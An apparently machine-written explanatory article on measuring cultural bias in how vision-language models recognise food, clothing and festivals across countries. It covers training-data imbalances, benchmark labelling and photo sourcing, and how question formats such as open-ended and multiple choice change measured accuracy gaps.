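# Cultural bias in how vision-language models recognise the food, clothing and festivals of different countries

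## What the models are asked to do and why countries can differ

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal language model, is a language model that takes both pictures and text as input. People use these models to describe photographs, search through them and answer questions about them, but the models' answers are better for some parts of the world than for others. A model usually names the right country for a dish, garment or festival more often when it is British or South Korean than when it comes from Myanmar or Azerbaijan. Researchers call this difference cultural bias. To study it, they usually collect photographs from several countries, label each with its country, ask a model the same questions about all of them and compare the scores.

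### One photograph, three questions

A tester might show a model a photograph of plov, a dish of rice with meat, spices and vegetables, from a family table in Azerbaijan. In item naming, the tester asks "What is this dish?", and "plov" is correct whatever the country. In country identification, the tester asks "Which country is this dish from?" Asked this way, the question is open-ended, meaning the model answers in its own words.

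The tester can also offer five countries to choose from, so a model that picks at random is right one time in five. How much knowledge the question requires depends on the wrong options. For a photo of plov, recognising the rough region is enough if the wrong options are Japan, Mexico, Kenya and Italy, but if they are Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Iran and Turkey, the model has to distinguish one country's plov from another's.

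A photograph of pilaf may not show which country the dish comes from. Azerbaijani cooks traditionally serve the rice, meat and herbs on separate platters, while Central Asian cooks simmer the rice in the stew, but a close-up of a full plate may not show either practice. The dish also belongs to more than one country. In 2016 UNESCO added both Uzbek palov and Tajik oshi palav to its list of intangible heritage (Gazeta.uz, 2016). A model that answers "Uzbekistan" for a photograph labelled "Azerbaijan" has therefore made an understandable mistake.

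Results depend a good deal on which question the models are asked. In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on food, clothing and festivals from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the UK and the US. All three were much better at naming Azerbaijani dishes than at naming the country they came from. The researchers suspect that dishes from the Caucasus, Turkey and the Middle East look so alike that the models can give a generic name such as "plov" or "kebab" more easily than they can identify Azerbaijan. The researchers asked for item names only in the food category, because many garments and festivals have no specific name, or only one that is widely known, and even native annotators struggled to label them.

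### From picture to answer

Most current models reach an answer in two stages. First, software cuts the picture into small squares, and an image encoder, a neural network usually trained separately beforehand, turns them into lists of numbers called image features. In the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 squares, and one of 448 by 448 becomes 1,024. The language model then uses the features to produce an answer.

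The encoder's earlier training commonly uses pictures from the web and their captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) describes this training for SigLIP, a widely used encoder. One network turns each picture into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and the similarity *s* between the two vectors measures how well the picture and caption match. For a picture and its own caption, the training penalty is log(1 + exp(*b* − *ts*)), which shrinks as *s* grows. For a picture and somebody else's caption, it is log(1 + exp(*ts* − *b*)), which shrinks as *s* falls. Training also adjusts the numbers *t* and *b*. After billions of pairs, the vectors for pictures lie close to the vectors for the words that people wrote about them. Training therefore pushes the encoder to separate Azerbaijani plov from Uzbek plov if captions distinguish them often enough, but does so very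 little if the captions mostly read "delicious rice dish".

In the second stage, the language model receives the features before the tester's question, much as if they were words. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats until the answer is complete. In the simplest setting, it always adds the most probable piece. Suppose the model sees the plov photograph and assigns a probability of 40% to "Uzbekistan" and 30% to the correct answer, "Azerbaijan". It will answer "Uzbekistan" every time and score zero on that photograph, the same as a model with no information about Azerbaijani food.

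Not every model follows this design. Kimi K3's developers train its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some recent models have no separate encoder. Brown and colleagues compared these designs using the same total amount of computing for each. Models with encoders trained from scratch did as well as those with previously trained encoders, while models without an encoder did worse on questions about pictures. Brown and colleagues did not break down their results by country. But all these models learn from pictures paired with text, so a shortage of such pairs can affect any of them.

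### Where a country can lose out

A country can be at a disadvantage in the first stage because the web has few captioned pictures of its food, clothing and festivals. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If the encoder doesn't distinguish two kinds of plov, the language model can only guess which one is in the picture.

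Training pictures are spread very unevenly across countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined English captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, in three large training collections. Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. A country's share was strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.82). *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) also reports that countries with a larger share of world GDP tend to be more visible in five collections of pictures and text.

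The Basu figures are of limited use here, partly because more than half of the captions named no place, so nobody knows where those pictures came from. The study also deliberately left out food and festivals because they take different forms in different cultures. It did include wedding dresses and jewellery, but its figures describe the general supply of pictures rather than the supply for a particular dish such as plov.

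The language of the captions also matters. In Spanish captions, South America's share rose from 1.8% to 26.4%, so a developer who keeps only English captions discards much of the data from the continent. Pouget and colleagues show that this can cause errors. A model they trained on English captions alone mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, while a model trained on captions in all languages identified it correctly.

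The second disadvantage comes from the text a model is trained on, which may contain little that connects plov with Azerbaijan even if the model recognises the dish well. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues, 2025) isolated this step by giving two language models only the name of a dish, in Russian or Ukrainian, and asking for its country of origin. The models answered more accurately for dishes that often appeared alongside their correct country in a large public collection of web text. Accuracy rose even more steeply with the *proportion* of a dish's country mentions that were correct. For a shared dish such as plov, a hundred pages that mention it with Azerbaijan therefore help less if a thousand others mention it with Russia.

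The same researchers also showed the models pictures, with and without the dish's name. Adding the name improved the country answer for most dishes but made it worse for a few. The improvement suggests that part of the difficulty was naming the dish from its picture. All this evidence is correlational, and the web collection is a stand-in for the text the models learned from. More evidence is needed to show whether such shortages explain the models' particular mistakes.

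### A gap is not yet a bias

Per-country accuracy is the share of test pictures labelled with one country that the model answers correctly. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two countries, or two groups of countries, in percentage points. If a model gets 90 of 100 British pictures right and 40 of 100 Azerbaijani ones, the gap is 50 points. Gaps can be that large in practice. In the test by Kim and colleagues, accuracy at identifying the country was generally between 80% and 100% for the UK, the US and South Korea, but one model, InternVL, scored below 20% on Azerbaijani food, Azerbaijani clothing and Myanmar's food.

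A performance gap is a measurement, and calling it bias adds a claim about its cause or its fairness. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, argues that labelling a system "biased" always involves a value judgement, and that researchers should spell out the values behind it. Researchers use the term loosely. Of the papers that Bhandari reviews, one uses "bias" for the performance gap between Western and East Asian pictures, while another uses it for stereotypes and clashes of values. Kim and colleagues mostly use it for a change in the model's answer when the person in the picture looks different.

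A gap between a model's scores for two countries can come from the test as well as from the model. Suppose the Azerbaijani half of a test is full of dishes that five neighbouring countries also cook, such as plov, and the Korean half is full of kimchi. The model will do worse on Azerbaijan, but so might a cook from Baku who sees only the photographs, and much of that gap would come from the test. If people who know each culture do equally well on both halves and the model does not, the photographs are much less likely to be the cause.

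A difference between countries can still be unfair when its cause is innocent. Users in Azerbaijan get worse service even if nobody intended the country to have few captioned pictures.

### Earlier tests: bridegrooms, soap and toilet paper

Researchers found such differences well before models could answer questions in sentences. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced where the photographs in two standard training collections came from. They could locate about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and more than 32% of those came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2% from India. Around 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could locate came from the United States.

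The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these men as chain mail, a kind of armour. In every picture the researchers checked, the classifier relied on the man's face rather than his wedding clothes.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial services and one research model on household items. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each family's income. All six systems mistook a bar of soap in Nepal for food. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with under $50 a month than for homes with over $3,500, and some 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia or Burkina Faso than for the United States. (The paper's introduction gives the *error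 rate* as lower in poor homes, evidently a slip.) The researchers proposed that the gaps arose because the training pictures came from too few places and their collectors had started from English words. Some clothing styles and cultural events have no English word to search for.

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, used a later version of the same photographs to test CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match. For each topic, they took as many of CLIP's best-scoring pictures as there were true examples, then counted how many true examples were missing. CLIP missed 86.5% of the pictures from the poorest quarter. For "toilet paper", it found 86.5% of the pictures from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Here too the gap partly reflects what is in the pictures, because in some poor homes the photograph labelled "toilet paper"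 shows grass, leaves or a newspaper. The researchers say that nobody should expect CLIP to do well on those.

These older systems could not answer an open-ended question about plov, because the classifiers returned short labels and CLIP could only match images with text. Their scores therefore don't show how large the gaps are in 2026 models. Two of the three studies were also more about income than culture.

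### Who may be harmed

A wrong country name causes harm only when someone relies on it, and there is little research on who does. Bhandari checked 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias in language technology. Twelve identified the people directly affected vaguely or not at all. Seven gave a specific example of harm, and sixteen were vague about how the harm would change people's use of the technology. One person did this small review for a university course, and most of the papers concern text rather than pictures, but its findings fit the evidence below.

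The best-documented case involves blind and partially sighted people, who often cannot check a description against the picture. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, surveyed 106 people with visual impairments. They found that 87% used or would use AI for visual assistance, including cooking and choosing clothes, and some reported that it often fails to interpret multicultural cues. The researchers then read 100 captions that the two best models wrote for culture-related photographs taken by blind people. About a third were accurate but generic, such as one that described a South Korean 500-won coin as an elegant coin with a bird in flight.

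The missing detail and users' complaints are documented, but how the lack of detail affects them is not, and the survey does not compare countries. Automatic scores are a weak substitute for reading the captions. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) found that such scores did not line up well with human judgement.

Nwatu and colleagues showed that CLIP leaves out most pictures from poor homes when it retrieves images by topic. An image search engine built on CLIP would probably do the same, but they did not test a working search engine or its users.

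Cultural misrecognition could plausibly harm teaching and moderation, but none of these studies followed a classroom or a moderation queue to see how often it does. A pupil who asks a model about a family photograph of Azerbaijani plov and is told that the dish is Uzbek may learn something false, or may conclude that the model leaves out Azerbaijan. A moderation system that misreads a ceremony could remove harmless pictures. It could also let urgent ones through, since models have mistaken emergencies for celebrations.

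## Choosing the items, the country labels and the photographs

To mark a model's answers, a tester has to decide which country counts as correct. It could be the country where the item originated, the one people now associate with it, the one where it was made, or the one where it was photographed. These are usually the same, but not always. Tempura probably goes back to Portuguese visitors to sixteenth-century Japan, though nearly everyone now calls it Japanese. Sushi made and photographed in Paris is Japanese only by origin and association.

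Published tests base their country labels on different things. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, asked models for the country from which a dish, garment or musical instrument "originally comes". Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *The World Wide Recipe*, asked volunteers for dishes closely connected to their own lives, so their labels record an association with a country. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Crossroads of Continents*, tested models on household photographs from Dollar Street, where the label is the location of the home.

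Scores can mislead when the question and the country label don't match. If a tester asks "Which country is this dish from?" but marks the answer by where the photograph was taken, a model that answers "Japan" for the sushi photographed in Paris is marked wrong for a correct answer. These errors fall mostly on countries with many foreign restaurants, so France or the UK could look harder for models than it is. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in SEA-VL, a large collection of pictures from Southeast Asia. Its submission form has separate fields for where the contributor took the picture and the country to which it is relevant. Any tester who collects new photographs can do the same with almost no extra work.

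### Items that several countries share

Plov, baklava, batik and songket each belong to more than one country, whichever definition the tester picks. The simplest rule assigns each photograph to one country, so the answer "Turkey" is marked wrong for a tray of baklava labelled "Greece". This lowers scores for countries that share many dishes with their neighbours, such as Azerbaijan, which shares plov.

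A tester can instead accept a set of countries. *CAIRe* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram et al., 2025) did this for azulejos, which are painted glazed tiles, accepting Portugal, Spain, Brazil, Morocco and Mexico. A set for plov would include at least Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. Accepting several countries removes the unfair errors but makes guessing easier. A model that picks at random from 20 countries would be right 5% of the time when one country is correct and 25% of the time when five are. If the set for baklava includes both Turkey and Azerbaijan, a model that always answers "Turkey" would score 100% on Azerbaijani baklava.

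The third option is to ask people in each country how relevant a picture is to their own country. Yayavaram and colleagues recruited 200 people, 20 in each of ten countries, who rated 400 pictures from 1 to 5. Each picture then has an average score for each country instead of one label. For example, a photograph of batik might average 4.8 in Indonesia, 4.2 in Malaysia and 1.5 in Germany (invented numbers), and a tester could give partial credit for "Malaysia".

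Graded labels are expensive, and they are hard to compare across countries because people use rating scales differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If the tester turns scores into a yes or no with a cut-off of 4, the same opinion could count as a yes in the United States and a no in Japan. Comparing each rating with the average for the rater's country would reduce the problem. Raters may also claim a dish out of pride, and if they are asked only about their own country, they have no reason to consider a neighbour's claim.

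Batik and songket show why the choice matters for clothing too. Irawan and colleagues treat batik from Indonesia and songket from Malaysia as a difficult pair. A model can in principle tell the cloths apart, because makers pattern batik with wax and dye and weave songket with metallic thread. But people in both countries make both cloths, so recognising the cloth doesn't establish which country it comes from. Under the one-country rule, a model that has learned to associate batik with Indonesia can be marked wrong on a photograph of Malaysian batik.

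A practical compromise is to store both the country each picture came from and the set of countries that count as correct. Each picture counts towards the accuracy for the country it came from. The tester can then report a strict score, which accepts only that country, and a lenient score, which accepts any country in the set. Suppose a model's strict scores are 90% for South Korea and 40% for Azerbaijan, and its lenient scores are 92% and 75%. The accuracy gap shrinks from 50 points to 17, which suggests that most of it came from shared dishes and much less from pictures for which the model named no acceptable country.

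### Museum records as the answer key

Museum objects seem to avoid these disputes, because a curator has usually recorded who made each one and where. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) uses such records as the correct answers for 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and the Getty in Los Angeles. It includes 50 objects for each combination of region (the Americas, the ancient Mediterranean, Europe and East Asia) and type (ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture), except East Asian sculpture, which had too few objects.

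Nine models saw only the photograph and filled in five fields in their own words: title, culture, period, origin and creator. Another language model compared each answer with the museum's record. This second model agreed with human markers on 88% of the fields both had marked. The table gives percentages, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers published them. The intervals show roughly how far a score might move with a different sample of similar objects.

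| Model | Average over five fields | All five fields right | Culture | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 49.8 (47.7–51.9) | 7.0 (5.2–9.0) | 65.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.6 (46.5–50.8) | 7.6 (5.7–9.6) | 60.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.9 (44.7–49.1) | 7.9 (6.0–9.9) | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 46.6 (44.5–48.7) | 5.9 (4.2–7.7) | 57.7 | 49.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.1 (41.9–46.3) | 7.4 (5.6–9.3) | 52.9 | 46.0 |
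| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 42.3 (40.1–44.6) | 5.6 (4.0–7.4) | 62.3 | 48.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.5 (39.3–43.8) | 5.8 (4.0–7.6) | 46.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 40.2 (38.1–42.4) | 4.8 (3.3–6.4) | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 36.2 (34.2–38.1) | 2.1 (1.2–3.2) | 43.7 | 42.0 |

Many of the intervals overlap, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Most of the nine models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

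Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a butter pat, a tiny dish for a portion of butter, which the Union Porcelain Works, an American firm, made in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini called it European and placed it in eighteenth-century France. Qwen-VL-Max called it Japanese, and Pixtral-12B called it Chinese. The researchers conclude that models classify objects by the style they resemble rather than by who made them. A compote (a stemmed serving dish) from the same firm is stronger evidence, because Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the maker and still called the dish European.

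These are hand-picked cases, and the paper gives no count of how many errors follow style. Three models also identified three different styles in the butter pat, so one unmistakable style can't have misled them all. And a curator can turn a dish over to read the maker's mark, which a model can't do with a photograph.

The right answer in this example depends on the definition. If the tester had asked which tradition the butter pat's design imitates, "European" might have been a good answer. American workshops often copied European and Asian wares, so labelling objects by where they were made probably makes American ones especially hard to classify. *Polytropos* (2026), which covers museum objects from the same four regions, reports 80% accuracy on culture for East Asia (95% interval 71–88%), 56% for the ancient Mediterranean, 55% for Europe and 25% for the Americas (17–33%). Imitation may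 explain part of the 55-point gap between East Asia and the Americas, but nobody has measured how much.

The weakest region depends on the measure. When Jiang and colleagues required all five fields to be right, eight of the nine models scored highest on East Asia, while five scored lowest on Europe and only one scored lowest on the Americas.

Their "origin" field also records either where an object was made or where it was found. These places differ for the many Athenian cups that archaeologists have found in Etruscan tombs in Italy. A tester who uses museum records should check which place each one gives.

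### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Some researchers object to country labels altogether. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined a selection of cultural knowledge tests and found six that treat national borders as cultural borders. One puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". Following anthropologists, the researchers argue that states are political constructions shaped by colonisation and migration, and that a national label hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within the country as well as communities that live outside it.

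Oh and colleagues make the related complaint that most tests reduce culture to trivia or nationality. They also argue that measures such as accuracy allow only one correct answer, and so penalise variation that people in the culture would accept.

Both are position papers about language models in general, and AlKhamissi and colleagues deliberately left out tests that use pictures, but their objection applies to pictures too. Magomere and colleagues compared their dishes with WorldCuisines, a food collection built from Wikipedia and Wikimedia. WorldCuisines has a single entry for "pottage", linked to many countries and illustrated with a picture of potato pottage with truffle. Magomere and colleagues' Nigerian contributors had named three dishes that fall under that word (adalu, úkwà and akìdì), and a Nigerian adviser to the project confirmed that they are distinct.

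Most researchers who use country labels accept this criticism but use the labels anyway. *SoS* (2026), a study of image generators, lists the use of country names among its limitations, and Yayavaram and colleagues say this is one of the limitations most often acknowledged in the field. Country labels do have practical advantages. Contributors nearly always know which country a picture comes from, testers can compare dozens of countries in the same way, and the results can be compared with other national figures, such as the number of training pictures from each country. Even AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can be useful as one layer among several, for example in comparisons or for regulators.

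Country labels are good enough for comparing averages across many countries. They can show whether a model does worse on pictures from low-resource countries than on British ones, whether a new version has narrowed the gap, or where a developer should look for more pictures. But they can't support the claim that a model "understands Nigerian culture". A model might score 70% on Nigeria because it recognises Yoruba dishes well and Hausa dishes hardly at all, and the average wouldn't show the difference. Country labels also can't show how a model handles Kurdish clothing, which belongs to a people spread over several states, or the food of Turkish families in Germany.

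Labels can be more specific than a country. Yayavaram and colleagues let the user type in any label, and their test pictures include sets for the states of India, the cities of Indonesia and Native American tribes. Finer labels leave fewer pictures for each group and fewer people who can check them. People also find it hard to place pictures precisely. Mukherjee and colleagues asked 14 people to place a sample of computer-generated pictures, and they got the continent right 78% of the time, the part of the continent 48% and the country 22%. A sensible approach is to record a region, language or community for every picture, report results by country, and then look at how results vary within any country that has enough pictures.

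### Which items go on the list

The list of items can favour a country even before photographs are chosen. Lists taken from Wikipedia have more entries for subjects that Wikipedia covers in more detail. WorldCuisines, for instance, has ten separate entries for Italian stuffed pasta. In an item-naming test, this would make Italian items harder to name, because the model would have to tell one stuffed pasta from another. It would probably make Italy easier to identify in a country identification test, since many of its pictures would show familiar variations on a famous dish.

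Magomere and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by asking people directly. In April and May 2024 they circulated an online form through social networks and local volunteers. They built the website to work on slow 2G phone connections, and about 62% of contributors used a phone. The resulting dataset, World Wide Dishes, has 765 dishes linked to 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The researchers searched WorldCuisines for the same names and did not find 462 of the dishes. Some of those may be listed under another spelling, and the paper elsewhere gives a more cautious figure of at least 415, which is still more than half.

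The volunteers were spread unevenly across the world. *The Human Labour of Data Work*, a 2025 paper on the same project, counts 512 dishes for Africa, 172 for Asia, 58 for Europe, 39 for North America, 11 for South America and 3 for Oceania. Some dishes count more than once because the project links them to several places. The tilt towards Africa is not a failure, since the researchers were deliberately looking for neglected food. But three dishes are too few to give a meaningful accuracy for Oceania, and a single average over the whole collection would mostly reflect accuracy on African food.

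Fixed quotas limit how many items any one country or region contributes. Irawan and colleagues allowed at most five items per category for each of 57 countries, and at most seven countries from any one part of the world. They left out festivals because no single object identifies a festival. The quotas did not balance the categories, and the final set had 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 instruments, so their overall score mainly reflects performance on food. Reporting each category separately, or giving the categories equal weight in the average, would correct this.

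Another way to choose items is to hire local experts, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *MMAC* for MMAC-bench. This test has 27,000 questions in ten languages about China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. The members of each country's team were native speakers who had lived there for more than ten years. They wrote at least 56 keywords for each theme, including food and clothing, and then looked for matching texts and pictures. Some questions are about differences within a country, such as which Mongolian group's robes have longer hems for warmth.

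Most of these questions require more than identifying the country. A typical one shows a lake and asks for the local delicacies of the city where it lies. The teams also wrote a text-only version of each question, replacing the picture with a description ("the city where West Lake is located") and keeping the same answer options. A tester can then see whether a model fails because it doesn't recognise the lake or because it doesn't know the food. Models generally did better on the text-only versions.

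The fourteen models scored highest on South Korea, averaging 64.0% over the different forms of the questions, and Vietnam was close behind at 63.0%. Mongolia was among the lowest-scoring countries. Zheng and colleagues attribute South Korea's lead to the worldwide spread of its popular culture. That is plausible, but each team wrote its own questions, so the Mongolian and Korean sets may not be equally difficult. As with plov and kimchi, the way to check is to test people from each country, in this case people who had no part in writing the questions. CulturalVQA, another picture test, includes a human baseline of this kind.

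### Where the photographs come from

Scraping the web is the quickest way to collect photographs. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared it with asking contributors for pictures. Their software measured how closely each web picture resembled a reference set of Southeast Asian pictures and kept about one or two in a thousand. This took four days, and reviewers judged about 85% of the pictures relevant to the region. Contributors, who could submit only photographs they owned, needed 85 days to supply about 10,000, of which at least 89% were relevant. The researchers recommend scraping for large training sets and contributors for difficult tests.

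For a test, the four-point difference in relevance matters less than which pictures the filter throws away. Such a filter favours pictures that look like those already in the reference set, so it can reject an ordinary family lunch and keep a famous dish. Yayavaram and colleagues ran a similar risk with their 200 web photographs. They used an image encoder to find the eight best matches for descriptions such as "A realistic photo of greetings in Nigeria" and picked one of the eight by hand. A photograph of a Nigerian greeting that the encoder did not connect with Nigeria had little chance of getting into the test, yet a model with a similar encoder would be most likely to fail on such pictures. Testers can check for this by showing people from each country a random sample of the rejected pictures and counting how many belong to that country.

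Irawan and colleagues used Wikimedia Commons, the picture library behind Wikipedia, because it has named items and clear licences. Its coverage depends on what its volunteers are interested in, and a single picture may have to represent a dish that is made in many ways, as with the pottage with truffle. Someone who knows the dish can easily check the picture and reject it if it is a poor example.

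Geotagged photographs record the camera's coordinates. They are plentiful, and Country211, a widely used test of country recognition, consists of them. But the coordinates show only where someone took the picture, so sushi photographed in Paris is labelled France. The photographs also include street signs and landscapes, which let a model identify the country without recognising the food or clothing. A tester who uses these photographs for cultural items needs a local person to confirm that each picture shows the item and that the item belongs to the country on the label.

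Photographs from local contributors are closest to what people actually eat and wear, but datasets built with local contributors don't always use their photographs. The local experts for MMAC-bench found their pictures on the web, under Creative Commons licences. World Wide Dishes made photographs optional, and its organisers later added openly licensed images for some dishes, so it is more reliable as a list of dishes than as a set of pictures. SEA-VL does consist partly of people's own photographs, but it received far more from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia. SEA-VL also warns that such pictures tend to show the more popular parts of modern life. A tester can compensate by setting a minimum number of photographs for each country and paying someone to travel outside the cities, although this is slow.

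Generated pictures are the cheapest source of images and the least trustworthy. Magomere and colleagues used three image generators to make pictures of dishes from five African countries and the United States, and had people from each country judge the results. DALL-E 3 produced the correct food for 83% of the American images but only 16% of the Nigerian ones. African dishes also tended to appear in rough clay bowls, regardless of how people actually serve them. The best generator that Cahyawijaya and colleagues tried averaged 1.42 on a three-point scale for correctness for Southeast Asian food, while real photographs scored close to 3. These generators date from 2022 to early 2025, and newer ones may well be more accurate. Still, a tester shouldn't use a generated picture until someone who knows the item has confirmed that it is correct.

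### When one country's pictures are too easy

Some photographs contain clues to the country besides the item itself. A Korean stew may sit beneath a menu in Hangul, the Korean script, and a British street party may be full of Union Jacks, while a photograph of Azerbaijani plov may show only a plate. Models can respond strongly to such clues. When Irawan and colleagues pasted a small flag of another country into the corner of a picture, accuracy fell by as much as 18.4%. A flag of the correct country would presumably raise accuracy, but they did not test that.

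To check for these clues, the tester first runs text-recognition software over all the pictures, looks for flags, and compares how often each country's pictures contain readable text or flags. If 30% of the South Korean pictures have readable Korean and 2% of the Azerbaijani ones have readable Azerbaijani, the comparison is unfair. The tester then crops or blurs the clues and asks the model again. The item's name should also stay out of the question, because a name such as *Wakizashi*, a short Japanese sword, can reveal the country. When Jiang and colleagues gave two models only the museum's name and the object's title, the models still got the culture right 32% and 37% of the time, against about 60% with the picture.

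MMAC-bench uses a further check that works even when the tester doesn't know what the clue might be. Zheng and colleagues asked models to explain their answers and compared the explanations with the facts that each question required. Between 5% and 20% of the leading commercial models' correct answers came with an explanation that contradicted or left out those facts. An explanation doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, but if it cites a sign on the wall as the reason for choosing Korea, the tester knows to look at that picture again.

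Pictures can also be too typical. If every Japanese photograph shows a kimono under cherry blossom and the Burmese ones show people on their way to work, models will score higher on Japan. The clearest sign that typical pictures are easier comes from a test by Mukherjee and colleagues, who asked models to name the part of the world shown in real photographs from Dollar Street and in images generated by DALL-E 3. The generated images were full of flags and other national clichés. LLaVA, an open model, was right for 78% of the generated images and 37% of the photographs, and GPT-4V was right for 56% and 36%. The two sets differ in other ways as well, and both models are now old, so the size of the difference matters less than its direction.

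To keep differences in photographic style from skewing the comparison, the tester can ask people from each country to rate every picture on a scale from "postcard" to "everyday" and then compare countries only on pictures with similar ratings. If one country has too few everyday pictures, a dozen contributors with phones can usually supply more. The tester can also see whether the model's accuracy drops when a dish appears on an ordinary kitchen table instead of in a postcard-style picture.

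Finally, the model may have seen the same photograph in training, perhaps with a caption that named the country. This is most likely for Wikimedia and other popular web pictures, and it helps the countries that have the most of them. When the training collection is public, software can search it for copies. Yayavaram and colleagues made sure that none of their hand-collected pictures exactly matched an image in the database that their system consults, but an exact-match search would miss a resized or cropped copy. A person has to check the results of a search for near-copies. In SEA-VL, only 59% of the top pairs flagged by the best method were real duplicates, compared with 2% for a traditional method based on image fingerprints.

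For models whose training data is secret, the tester can ask the model whether it recognises the specific picture. GPT-4.1-mini gave identifications for 16 of the 750 museum objects in Pothen, and Jiang and colleagues could confirm only three. This is some reassurance, but a model may have learned from a caption that a dish is Azerbaijani without being able to identify the picture's source. The safest check is a fresh set of photographs, taken after the model's training ended and never posted online. If accuracy for the UK is ten points higher on the old pictures than on the new ones, while accuracy for Azerbaijan is equal on both, then about ten points of the gap between the two countries on the old pictures probably come from UK pictures that were in the model's training data.

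## Asking the question: open answers, multiple choice and the language of the prompt

The way a tester asks about a set of photographs can double the accuracy gap between two regions or eliminate it, even with the same models and photographs. The largest published demonstration of this uses Country211, which has 100 geotagged photographs from each of 211 countries and territories.

### One set of photographs, three formats

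Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, showed the photographs to six models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Aya Vision. In the open-ended format, the model named the country, explained its choice and rated its confidence. In the random format, it chose between the correct country and four others drawn at random from the remaining 210. In the similar format, most of the wrong options bordered the correct country, and some were countries the researchers considered culturally close to it, such as Mexico for Spain.

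The table gives the average accuracy of the six models, in per cent.

| Region | Open-ended | Random options | Similar options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 83.8 | 71.6 |
| North America | 41.9 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| Southeast Asia | 41.7 | 81.7 | 67.5 |
| North Africa | 31.9 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 77.5 | 57.9 |
| Middle East | 29.3 | 77.1 | 68.4 |
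| Central Asia | 26.7 | 78.1 | 53.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 26.6 | 75.9 | 53.4 |
| Northern Europe | 25.3 | 79.4 | 60.6 |
| South America | 20.4 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Oceania | 19.0 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Caribbean | 13.6 | 71.4 | 50.5 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 68.2 | 57.0 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Mean of the 16 regions | 27.7 | 76.1 | 63.1 |

In the open-ended format, the models scored 38 points higher on South Asia than on Central America. In multiple choice, the gap was 17.5 points with random options, and Central America was 0.7 points ahead with similar options. A company could therefore make a model look even-handed by reporting only the last result, even though the figure would be accurate.

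The order of the regions also changes, but only in the similar column. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.93 between the open-ended and random columns but only 0.26 between the open-ended and similar columns.

Suppose a model mistakes a photograph of Honduras for Mexico. In the open-ended format it answers "Mexico" and scores nothing. With four random wrong options, Mexico is on the list only about once in 52 questions. The rest of the time the model can pick Honduras, often because it is the only Latin American country on offer. This narrows the gap. (Lucky guesses, for which a tester can correct, explain only a small part of the narrowing.)

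Open-ended scores can also be low for reasons that have little to do with what a model knows. Country211 counts many territories as countries, and the six models averaged 1.5% on Guadeloupe and 0% on Svalbard and Jan Mayen. "France" and "Norway" would be defensible answers, but they don't match the labels. The Caribbean has many such territories, which probably lowers its average.

Namibia's score of zero on open-ended questions looks like a scoring error. None of the 600 answers counted as correct, yet the models scored 85.4% on Namibia in multiple choice with random options. Kadiyala and colleagues used standard country codes as labels, and Namibia's two-letter code is NA, which common data software reads as a missing value. This may explain the zero, though it is a guess. A tester who finds a country at exactly zero should read some of the answers before concluding that the model failed.

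### How the wrong options shape the result

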